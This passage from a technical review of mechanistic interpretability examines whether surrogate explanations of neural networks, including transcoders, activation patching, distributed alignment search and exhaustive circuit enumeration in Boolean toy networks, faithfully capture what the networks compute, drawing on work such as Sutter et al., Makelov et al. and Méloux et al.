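Both results fit the theory, but a faithful surrogate could have produced them too. Cross-layer transcoders are designed to merge repeated steps into a single early unit, as they did with the Copenhagen path, and a unit that replaces ten identical steps looks the same as one that skips ten different steps.

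Ameisen and colleagues had noticed this risk. In their per-layer graph, Copenhagen units activated a Denmark unit, and the two groups then reinforced each other. This interaction did not appear in their cross-layer graph, which they acknowledged would be unfaithful if the interaction was real.

The two types of transcoder produced very different explanations of one prediction by Gemma 2 2B. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and the model predicts "sell" from the words before it. With the per-layer transcoders, the prediction appeared to come from two mechanisms combined, one favouring words related to selling and the other favouring present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb mechanism, and its graph looked like pure memorisation.

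The researchers tested whether the verb mechanism was real. Its units became active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers pushed the model's internal state against these units, its prediction changed from "sell" to "selling". The prediction changed similarly on a licence they had made up.

This is good evidence that the model has an internal direction that affects verb forms, and that the cross-layer graph left it out. It doesn't establish that the rest of the per-layer account is correct. The researchers point out that the model might use a lookup table here, in which case the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. They could settle such a question in the toy network by reading the weights they had set, but for Gemma they had no known mechanism to check against.

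Shabalin and Piotrowski report another indirect sign, which they too call preliminary. In two public cross-layer transcoders, the more of its output a unit wrote to later layers, the less it tended to resemble any neuron in the layer it read, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across models and layers.

### Copying a block neuron by neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested imitation against known parts of a real language model. They took one perceptron block of Gemma 3 4B, with 10,240 neurons, and trained new blocks of the same design to reproduce its outputs. A copy with the full number of neurons could in principle match the original exactly. They counted an original neuron as matched if some neuron in the copy had similar incoming and outgoing weights.

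| Neurons in the copy | Original neurons matched | Maximum if each neuron matches one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 100% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 50% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 12.5% |

As the copies got smaller, the share of matched neurons fell much faster than the quality of the predictions. The largest copy left 2.3% of the variation in the block's outputs unexplained. The smallest left 15.2% unexplained, although it matched fewer than 1 in 100 of the original neurons.

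One original neuron responds to the opening bracket of an aside. A copy without a matching neuron still reproduced some of that neuron's effect, mainly through neurons that respond to other punctuation. The most important of these responds to dashes, and the original bracket neuron was usually active where the dash neuron was most active. The copy did have a neuron for opening brackets before citations, but that neuron pushed the output in the wrong direction. Someone who studied only the copy would misunderstand how the original block handles brackets.

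### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

Many surrogates with the wrong steps give wrong outputs on some inputs, unlike the lookup table for XOR. The simplified transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* are an example. Friedman and colleagues trained the original networks instead of setting the weights by hand, but their bracket task has a known solution.

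In that task, the network reads a sequence of brackets of 20 types and predicts which type closes next. An algorithm written by people solves it with two layers. The first works out how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket. Plots of the trained network's internal states suggested that it had learned something similar.

The second step uses attention. The network computes a list of numbers called a *query* for the current position and another called a *key* for each position it can look back to, then takes information mostly from the positions whose keys best match the query. In this network, each query and key had 32 numbers. The researchers simplified these lists by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most on 1,000 training sequences.

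With just four directions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on bracket arrangements that had appeared in training with different bracket types. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. A researcher who trusted the simplified network because of the first test would have thought the original generalised much worse than it did.

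When the simplified network made an error, it often attended to a position an even number of places away from the correct one. Whether a bracket's depth is odd or even is prominent in the keys and queries, so the simplification kept that information, but it lost some of the finer detail that distinguishes, for example, depth 3 from depth 5. The coarse information was enough for the short sequences in the familiar test.

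Another simplification changed the attention so that the network attended only to the best-fitting position. This version matched the original well on new arrangements. It diverged only when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified version slightly more so. Matching the original on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore didn't guarantee matching it on another.

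In the second task, the network predicted the next character of computer code. The researchers trained it on Java functions and tested it on three other programming languages. Simplified versions of the network matched the original more closely on Java than on the new languages, but showed no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting. The worst case involved words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on a new language. That component seemed to find the earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came next. Agreement of 75% is already poor, so testing only on Java would have revealed a problem, but not its full extent.

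Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unfamiliar inputs when building the simplification might close some of these gaps. But the simplification would still discard information that matters for generalisation but accounts for little of the variation in the network's internal states. They tested only small networks and simplified one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit at once might cause larger errors.

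*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of circuits on different versions of the task they came from. In one set of results for GPT-2, a circuit found on sentences about two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those sentences and −0.28 on passive sentences. A circuit found on the passive sentences scored −0.52 on them, so unfamiliar wording can't explain that result.

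## Testing a surrogate by intervening inside the network

The one-step surrogate in the previous section gave the right output on all 16 inputs, but forcing one value to zero showed that it did not match the network. The most common test of this kind instead takes the forced value from a run of the same network on a different input, so that the value is one the network produces in ordinary use.

### Swapping a value between two runs

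Researchers call this swap an *interchange intervention*, or *activation patching*. It needs two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes the base, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on the source, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and records the output of one component. The researcher then runs the model on the base, but replaces that component's output with the recorded one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component is probably important for recalling where landmarks are.

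To test a surrogate, the researcher makes the matching swap in the surrogate and checks whether it predicts the network's new output. This is enough to separate two of the XOR formulas. Suppose the network computes

- s = x AND NOT y
- t = y AND NOT x
- output = s OR t

and the surrogate computes

- u = x OR y
- v = x AND y
- output = u AND NOT v

If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1), swapping u in the surrogate changes it from 0 to 1. Since v stays at 0, the surrogate computes 1 AND NOT 0 and predicts an output of 1. In the network, s and t are both 0 on both inputs, so replacing s, t or both changes nothing, and the output stays at 0. This intervention reveals a difference between the surrogate and the network that no test on ordinary inputs could find.

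*Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) summarises many such tests:

IIA = (number of swaps after which the network gives the output the surrogate predicts) ÷ (number of swaps)

Four bases and four sources give 16 possible swaps of u. To run them, the researcher has to choose which part of the network stands for u. With s alone or t alone, the network's output matches the surrogate's prediction in 10 of the 16 swaps. With the whole hidden layer, it matches in 11. No other combination of s and t can do better, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) leave the network in the same state, while the surrogate's prediction often depends on which of them was the source or the base.

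An IIA of 11/16, or 69%, is no better than the score from leaving the network alone, because many swaps of u don't change the surrogate's output. An IIA score therefore needs a baseline, just as a fidelity score does.

The full relation behind the test is *causal abstraction*. For this, the alignment map has to translate interventions as well as states. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input and every intervention that the map can translate,

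translation of (network's state after the intervention) = algorithm's state after the translated intervention

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) report in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* that this perfect match is rare in practice, so researchers use IIA to measure how close a network comes to it. They normally test a random sample of swaps, so the sampling limits from earlier in the report apply if they fix the map before the test.

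### Variables spread over several neurons

A failed swap can also mean that the researcher looked in the wrong place. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network that computes x AND y:

- h₁ = 0.94x − 0.34y
- h₂ = 0.34x + 0.94y
- the output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8

An obvious hypothesis is that h₁ stands for x and h₂ for y. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable makes both variables 1, so the algorithm predicts "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the output is "false" and the hypothesis fails.

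The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating it back recovers x and y exactly. The network therefore stores both variables, but each is spread over both neurons. If the researcher rotates the state back, swaps the first coordinate, and reapplies the 20-degree rotation, every swap gives the predicted output.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such rotations automatically. It works as follows:

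1. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates of the rotated state will stand for each variable.
2. Pick a base and a source, make the swap in the algorithm, and record its output as the target.
3. Rotate the network's states for both inputs, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, undo the rotation, and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust the rotation to make the target output more likely, without changing the network's own weights.
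5. Repeat with many pairs, then measure IIA on new ones.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that coordinates not assigned to any variable hold information that the algorithm ignores. A later version of the method, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to assign to each variable.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair, then compares the two results. DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100%. They also tried to split the values DAS had located into separate representations of the objects, and could not. This is good evidence that the network computes the two intermediate results.

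A second experiment also reached 100% IIA, but the same check had a different result. A language model had learned to decide whether one sentence implies another when they differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the first word implies the second. The part of the network that DAS aligned with this variable contained the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. Replacing both words also replaces their relation, so every output changed as predicted. A researcher who relied on IIA alone would have concluded that the network computes the relation earlier than it does.

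### A theorem about unrestricted maps

DAS adjusts the map until the surrogate's predictions come true as often as possible. A rotation can do only so much to help a wrong surrogate, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any function that pairs states one to one with codes, so that it can always be undone. They proved that any algorithm that gives the right answers can then be perfectly aligned with any network that meets five assumptions:

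1. One can number the possible inputs, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every hidden layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. From every layer, each possible output is reachable: some state of that layer leads to it, without a tie.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. There is a separate neuron for each variable, the order of the layers respects which variables depend on which, and every hidden layer has at least one neuron to spare.
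5. The network gives the right output for every input.

The XOR network avoids the problem because (0, 0) and (1, 1) share a hidden state, which violates the second assumption. We can remove this exception with a small change, by adding a third hidden neuron, r, that copies x and has no effect on the output. The network still computes XOR from s and t in exactly the same way, but all four hidden states are now different. The output is 1 when s + t is greater than 0.5.

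The following construction, a small version of the proof, aligns this network with the wrong surrogate. First, the map gives each hidden state a code in which every single number identifies the input:

| Input | s, t, r | Code |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 4 |

The first number in the code will stand for u and the second for v, and the third is spare. If nothing is swapped, undoing the map returns the original state, so the network behaves normally.

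We can now repeat the swap that exposed the surrogate. Copying the first number from (1, 1) into the code for (0, 0) gives 4, 1, 1, which no ordinary input produces. The first number comes from (1, 1), so u is 1, and the second comes from (0, 0), so v is 0. The surrogate outputs 1 for these values. We can define the map to turn the code 4, 1, 1 back into any unused hidden state, so we choose one that makes the network output 1, such as s = 2, t = 0, r = 0.

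There are 60 mixed codes like this, and each can have its own hidden state that produces the output the surrogate predicts. IIA is then 100% for both u and v, although the network computes neither.

The general proof builds such a map layer by layer, using the spare neurons to carry the values of earlier variables forward. A small change in a state changes the network's output probabilities only slightly, so if a state leads to a certain output, all the states in some small region around it do too. Unused states never run out because such a region contains more states than even an infinite numbered list could hold, and the codes produced by the swaps would all fit on one.

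We learn almost nothing about the network from the alignment, because the map already contains the surrogate's answers. A perfect alignment also requires the algorithm and the network to give the same outputs when nothing is swapped. So under the first four assumptions, an unrestricted map can achieve a perfect alignment exactly when the outputs match on every input, which is what a fidelity of 1 on every input means.

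The assumptions are fairly realistic for large networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights keep all inputs distinct with probability 1. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network and found no two identical hidden states. The third assumption can fail in language models because some may be unable to rank certain tokens first, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

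### Maps that training can find

A proof that a map exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three types of map: one that used the neurons as they were, a linear one like the rotation in DAS, and a non-linear one. The non-linear map was a neural network whose steps can be reversed exactly.

Their most direct test used networks that they had trained to follow a known algorithm. Let A, B and C each be true or false, depending on whether a pair of objects matches. These two formulas always give the same output:

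- (A AND B) OR (B AND C)
- B AND (A OR C)

They trained one network to store the two intermediate values of the first formula in chosen neurons, and another to do the same for the second formula. They then tried to align both formulas with each network. These are the approximate results from the second layer onwards:

| Formula the network learned to use | Formula tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, non-linear map |
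|---|---|---|---|
| (A AND B) OR (B AND C) | The same | 100% | 100% |
| (A AND B) OR (B AND C) | The other | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| B AND (A OR C) | The same | 100% | 100% |
| B AND (A OR C) | The other | 65% | 100% |

The linear map identified the right formula both times, while the non-linear map made the wrong formula look just as good. But the experiment favoured the linear map, because training had put each variable in its own set of neurons.

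Non-linear maps could also align an algorithm with untrained networks. On the task with two pairs of objects, they reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. They did so even though the network couldn't do the task, which violated the theorem's fifth assumption.

For one algorithm, which copied the first object and then worked out the answer in a single step, IIA stayed near 50% with every map, even on the trained network. A non-linear map could reproduce over 99% of the training swaps when there were only 1,000, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%, even on the swaps used for training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that their map was probably too small to represent the complicated function that the theorem requires.

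They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm finds which name is repeated as the giver, then chooses the other. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps gave near-perfect IIA on models of every size when their weights were still random. IIA was somewhat lower, but still high, on the two small trained models, which couldn't do the task either.

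All of these scores come from swaps not used to train the maps. The maps worked on new examples, but their success still wasn't evidence about the network. Testing on fresh samples therefore has the same weakness for interventions inside the network as it does for outputs.

The fresh sentences contained familiar names. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and a completely different set for testing, the results distinguished the trained model, which could do the task, from the random 410-million-weight model, which could not. They found no map that worked on the random model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still had a perfect score, and the linear one did reasonably well.

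### Restricting maps to linear ones

The simplest response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, which would have prevented the most extreme results. In the largest Pythia model, the largest non-linear map reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training began. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only after full training, and their scores rose as the model got better at the task.

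But the restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that much research on language models relies on this assumption, and that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly. It also describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store the position of each symbol in the size of a number instead of in a separate direction. A linear search would miss this structure, just as a search of single neurons missed x and y in the AND network. Sutter and colleagues add that linear maps sometimes have a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can partly learn the task itself.

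Makelov and colleagues argue that linear maps can mislead in another way, even when they swap only one coordinate. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input, x, using three hidden neurons:

- H₁ = x
- H₂ = 0
- H₃ = x
- output = 2H₂ + H₃

H₁ changes with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it *disconnected*. H₂ could affect the output but never changes, so they call it *dormant*. Only H₃ carries the input to the output, yet a swap involving only H₁ and H₂ works perfectly.

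With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, a swap along the direction in which H₁ and H₂ rise together adds the same amount to both neurons, so that their average equals its value on the source. The average is 0.5 on the base and 2.5 on the source, so each neuron rises by 2.

| | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with H₃ swapped | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
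| Base with the average of H₁ and H₂ swapped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The disconnected neuron supplies the information about the source, and the dormant neuron passes it to the output. The network never uses this route on its own. Testing more pairs of inputs would not reveal this, because the swap gives the right output for every possible pair.

Makelov and colleagues expect the same thing in the perceptron blocks of real language models. Each block has many directions that have no effect on the block's output, and these can act as disconnected neurons. When they used DAS to study how GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name, DAS found a direction inside a perceptron block that seemed to record the order of the names, although earlier work had concluded that this block contributes almost nothing to the task. They similarly argue that an edit to a single fact in a model can succeed by activating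 a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show that the model stored the fact at that location.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that these swaps reveal real facts about how the network represents information.

Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is that the test for an illusion can reject a correct answer. In that test, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into the part that the output weights use and the part that the weights ignore, then swap only the used part. If the effect mostly disappears, they call the original direction illusory. Wu and colleagues apply the test to H₃, which everyone agrees is the real pathway in the copying network. Swapping all of H₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, but swapping only the used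 part changes it to 1.8, so the test classifies the one correct answer as illusory.

The output is 1.8 only because the remaining part is shorter than the original direction. Makelov and colleagues define a swap for directions of length 1, and stretching the part to that length gives an output of 5 again. But stretching does the same for the misleading direction through H₁ and H₂. Without stretching, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and H₃ only 20%. Neither version of the test correctly separates the two directions in this small example, so the objection to the test holds.

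Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. In the perceptron blocks of GPT-2, the directions that Makelov and colleagues found had an IIA between 0% and 4.2%, although the model's accuracy on the task was 91.6%. Anyone using IIA would have concluded that DAS had found nothing there. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much a swap reduces the model's preference for the original name. By that measure, a direction with an IIA of 4.2% had an effect of 46.7%. Wu and colleagues point out that a swap could score about 50% by lowering the probability of the original name from 50.5% to 50.25%, without changing the model's answer.

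The experiment on facts derived each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this breaks the basic rule that tests should use new data. The experiment also tests a trivial algorithm, "return the answer to the source", which fits any model that can be made to return that answer.

The two groups agree more than their wording suggests. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in the *residual stream*, the running total to which each part of a transformer adds its output. They confirmed this direction with other evidence and consider it a success for DAS. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% inside the perceptron block of the same layer.

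The low scores in GPT-2 are a good reason to doubt that DAS misled anyone there. That reason doesn't apply to the copying example, where the misleading direction has an IIA of 100%. The disagreement there is about what an explanation should describe. If it should describe how the network computes its answers in ordinary runs, the route through H₁ and H₂ is wrong, because setting both neurons to zero leaves every output unchanged, while setting H₃ to zero makes every output zero. This argument assumes that single neurons are the right parts to remove. Wu and colleagues see no reason to prefer neurons to other directions, and say the network has more than one correct explanation.

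Forbidding only the swaps that create states no input produces would still exclude the right explanation along with the wrong one. The swap through H₁ and H₂ creates such a state, but so does swapping H₃ alone, because H₁ and H₃ are always equal in ordinary runs.

### Weighing accuracy against the map's complexity

A researcher could allow non-linear maps but report how complex a map has to be to reach a given IIA. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer non-linear map worked from the start of training, while one- and two-layer maps reached a perfect score only later. The need for a complex map was a sign that the model had not yet learned the task.

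Nobody has a principled rule for weighing an alignment map's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an older debate about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed limits on what a probe could memorise, and scores that penalise long descriptions, but they never agreed on a solution. For alignment maps, Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. The comparison with a random network described earlier helps to detect a map that computes the algorithm itself, but a wrong algorithm could still score higher on the trained network than on the random one.

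### The older argument about computation

Philosophers had already faced a version of this problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount how Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 attacked the simple view that a physical object runs a program if it passes through states that can be matched, in order, with the program's states.

Matching a system's physical states to a program's states is far too easy if we can label them however we like. As a rock warms in the sun, it passes through a series of different physical states. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. If we label the rock's first and third states A, and its second and fourth B, the rock counts as having run the program. With suitable labels, it would also count as having run any other program with the same number of steps.

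David Chalmers replied that an object implements a program only if it has separate parts that correspond to parts of the program's state, and those parts affect each other as the program requires, even in situations that never arise. The labels on the rock don't specify what would have happened if one of its states had been different. Many philosophers thought requirements like these would solve the problem.

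Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of Putnam's argument, because it survives Chalmers's reply. Its maps assign separate parts of the network's state to separate variables, and they correctly predict what would happen if any variable took another value. The theorem is weaker in another respect, because it applies only to networks that already give the right outputs and have enough room for the algorithm. It therefore doesn't imply that a rock can play chess.

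They still accept the permissive definition of implementation. If a map lets someone control a network exactly as the algorithm predicts, they consider it a complete causal account of that network on those inputs. But they don't think every true account of this kind is a good explanation.

One of their examples is a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. It computes d₁, whether the first pair match, and separately computes d₂, the final answer, directly from all four objects. No part of the circuit is devoted to the second pair. But d₁ and d₂ are equal exactly when the second pair match, so a map can treat their equality as the missing variable. The two-step algorithm then counts as an abstraction of this circuit, even though the circuit takes a shortcut much like the one the cross-layer transcoder learned. Changing the missing variable requires rewiring the circuit so that d₂ depends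 on different inputs, which is much less natural than setting a value.

### Requiring the explanation to generalise

According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, an explanation is usually good because it predicts behaviour beyond the cases already studied. Researchers see only a small sample of what a network does, they often want to know how it will behave after further training, and the task may have no precise boundaries.

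They imagine a child who sees two shapes and two faces and can tell whether both pairs match or neither does. If the child checks each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, this explanation of the child's method was wrong or covered only a narrow range of cases. They also cite experiments in which researchers used linear maps to locate a variable inside a language model that was comparing a price with two limits. Checking that variable helped to predict whether the model would still answer correctly when irrelevant details of the task, such as the currency, changed.

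An artificial map is unlikely to pass this test. The code table for XOR has an entry for each of the four inputs and would have to be extended by hand for a fifth. A map that follows the network's own way of storing a variable has a better chance, because the network will put new inputs in the right place. This is the best argument for linear maps, though Geiger, Harding and Icard expect that different networks and tasks will need different restrictions on the map.

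The Pythia experiment with new names gives this proposal some support, since the map for the random model failed and the map for the trained model did not. But it tested only one algorithm, so it doesn't show whether new names would also expose a wrong algorithm in a network that can do the task. A natural next test would use the networks trained on A, B and C, because their right formula is known and non-linear maps gave both formulas nearly perfect scores on new swaps of the familiar kind.

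## Small networks in which every explanation can be listed

Researchers usually test only the explanations they think of, so when one scores well, they don't know how many others would have scored just as well. In a very small network, a computer can test every explanation. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks trained on Boolean functions such as XOR, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. They ran two searches, one for each of the two usual ways of building an explanation. In the first, they looked for circuits and then for logic gates that could describe each circuit's neurons. In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its variables.

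### Counting circuits and readings

A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has 18 connections. Keeping or deleting each one gives 2¹⁸, or 262,144, selections, and a computer can quickly run every selection on all four input combinations. With six neurons per layer there are 54 connections and about 18 quadrillion selections, so this approach only works on tiny networks.

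In one network trained on XOR, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each gave the right output on all four inputs with the rest of the network deleted.

They then counted the possible *readings* of each circuit. A reading treats every neuron's activity as a 0 or a 1 and assigns the neuron a logic gate that fits those values. An invented network with two hidden neurons shows how one circuit can have several readings:

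- p = ReLU(x + y)
- q = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- output = p − 2q, which counts as 1 if it is above 0.5

| x | y | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron q is active only when both inputs are 1, so it looks like an AND gate. The neuron p has three levels. If only 2 counts as "on", p is an AND gate too, but then the output neuron receives the same signals for (0, 0) and (0, 1), even though its output must differ between them. So 1 must also count as "on", which makes p an OR gate.

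The output neuron could then be either "p AND NOT q" or "p XOR q", since both fit the table. They differ only when p is off and q is on, which never happens. Swapping the labels "on" and "off" for p, for q, or for both, and adjusting the gates to match, gives three more readings of each gate, so this one circuit has eight readings in total.

The 85 circuits in the real network had an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 combinations of circuit and reading. These can't be counted as 45,500 separate mechanisms. In the invented network, for example, four of the eight readings are the same account with different labels, and an intervention rules out the other four. Forcing q to 1 while p is 0 makes the output −2, which counts as 0, whereas an XOR gate would output 1. The average is better evidence of how weakly a circuit's ordinary activity constrains the choice of gates.

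Similarly, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that two circuits made of different parts may still carry out the same computation.

### Two algorithms aligned with one network

The second search used interchange interventions. For each algorithm, Méloux and colleagues tried assigning its variables to different sets of neurons and kept the mappings with an IIA of 100%, meaning that the network responded to every swap as the algorithm predicted. They counted only *minimal* mappings, so that a successful mapping with irrelevant neurons added would not count as a new one.

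When two algorithms for XOR were tested on the same network, both had perfect minimal mappings to it, 159 in total. A researcher who had thought of only one algorithm would have found it in the network with a perfect score and had no reason to look for the other.

This result is more troubling in one respect than the previous section's theorem about unrestricted alignment maps. Those maps could be extremely complicated and could contain the algorithm's answers, whereas the maps here only specified which neurons to swap. A small sample can't explain the result either, because a network with four inputs has few enough possible swaps to test them all.

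Interventions still ruled out many candidates, but they didn't reduce the list to one. In a worked example, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 of their formulas for XOR, and only four could be aligned with the network. Fidelity would have left the other 52 in place.

### Which counts are complete

The list of 85 circuits is complete for that network if a circuit must be right on all four inputs and "removing" a part means deleting it. A researcher who tolerated some errors would have to accept more circuits.

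The other two counts are lower bounds on how many explanations fit, because the search allowed only some kinds of explanation. The readings use only logic gates, so they leave out any explanation that depends on a neuron's exact level, such as "p counts how many inputs are 1". The 159 mappings cover only two algorithms, and a third might have added more.

Méloux and colleagues also searched a network that recognises digits in images and found 3,209 valid circuits. This count is a lower bound too, because a network with that many inputs has too many possible circuits to search completely. The result shows that networks can have multiple valid circuits even when they don't compute Boolean functions.

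### Larger networks and additional tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Between the smallest and largest networks that Méloux and colleagues compared, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700.

One reason is that larger networks have room for duplicates. In the invented network, deleting either hidden neuron gives a wrong answer, so there is only one perfect circuit. If we add a neuron r that does the same as p, and let the output be 0.6p + 0.6r − 2.4q, the network still computes XOR, and it continues to do so if we delete either p or r. Copying one neuron therefore raises the number of perfect circuits from one to three, even if we delete only whole neurons and not individual connections.

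*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up that also used small Boolean networks, confirmed that larger hidden layers lead to significantly more equivalent circuits. It also found that on simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway but had more redundant circuits.

Training a network on several functions at once lowered the counts, whereas making it larger had raised them. Much of the drop may be because fewer circuits pass by luck. To pass on XOR, a circuit only has to get four answers right, so if its answers were random, it would have a one in 16 chance of passing. A second function on the same inputs adds four more answers, which reduces that chance to one in 256.

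A language model is vastly larger than these networks, which should increase the number of explanations, but it also has to get vastly more right, which should reduce the number. The toy experiments can't be used to calculate which effect is larger. Researchers can still apply the same exhaustive approach to a small piece of a large model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does this by testing every subset of a chosen group of neurons.

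### Choosing the smallest circuit

Méloux and colleagues don't think that taking the smallest of 85 circuits, as many circuit-finding methods try to do, is enough to settle on one explanation. Even a single sparse circuit can have several interpretations, and one of theirs had 24.

"Smallest" also has several meanings. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four of them using a toy network with two inputs and six components. The network combines the components' outputs by XOR, so the result is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

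| Component | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | 0 |

The components v₂ and v₃ cancel out, as do v₄ and v₅, so the whole network outputs x₂. A circuit that also outputs x₂ can be minimal in any of these senses:

- *Quasi-minimal*: removing at least one of its components breaks it. An example is the whole network, which fails without v₁ but still works without v₆.
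- *Locally minimal*: removing any one component breaks it. An example is v₁, v₂ and v₃, although removing v₂ and v₃ together does no harm.
- *Subset-minimal*: removing any set of components breaks it. An example is v₂ and v₄.
- *Cardinally minimal*: no working circuit has fewer components. Here this is v₁ alone.

This network has 64 possible sets of components, few enough to list by hand. Sixteen give the right output, five of those are subset-minimal, and one is the smallest. A search that removes one component at a time, until removing any other would change the output, guarantees only a locally minimal circuit. Here it would remove v₆ and then stop with five components, v₁ to v₅.

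Even the true smallest circuit can be wrong about how the network responds to an intervention. The circuit with only v₁ correctly identifies a component that would be enough on its own, but it also implies that v₂ is irrelevant, when forcing v₂ to change in the full network flips the output every time.

Ties can also occur, as with the two copying nodes described earlier. Encouraging sparsity during training does not help much either. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness* tried this with two methods and found only a weak correlation with having a unique circuit.

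### Competing circuits on unfamiliar inputs

The inputs of these networks don't have to be 0 or 1, so circuits that agree on all four Boolean inputs can still disagree on inputs between 0 and 1 or far outside that range. The blogger unruly abstractions used such inputs to compare circuits in *Which Circuit is it?*, a series of posts from 2026. The networks had two hidden layers of two to four neurons each. For XOR, several sets of neurons worked perfectly, and many of these sets did not contain one another, so they weren't just one circuit with extra parts. Each set also worked with several selections of connections. To keep the comparison manageable, the posts first compared only the version of each set with the most connections.

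One test added random noise to the inputs. Another moved them much further, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), where the right answer is still 1. In a network whose training included noisy inputs, neither test clearly separated the two leading circuits, numbered 34 and 44. For noisy inputs near (0, 0), circuit 44 seemed to follow the network's raw output more closely, but circuit 34 matched its final 0-or-1 answers more often.

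The author then trained a network with almost no noise. The circuits now differed more on the tests, but the tests gave conflicting rankings. Circuit 44 withstood noise better than circuit 47 but did worse on distant inputs.

Training noise matters because XOR specifies the output at only four points, the corners of a square. A network trained on just those points can draw the boundary between 0 and 1 almost anywhere else, depending on chance during training. Noisy examples also provide the correct outputs around each corner, which brings the network's boundary closer to the ideal one. However, they don't train the circuits separately. A circuit lacks the deleted parts that helped shape the full network's boundary, so its own boundary can be close to the network's in one region and far from it in another. A noise test measures agreement near the corners and a test on distant inputs measures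 agreement farther away, so different circuits can score best on the two tests.

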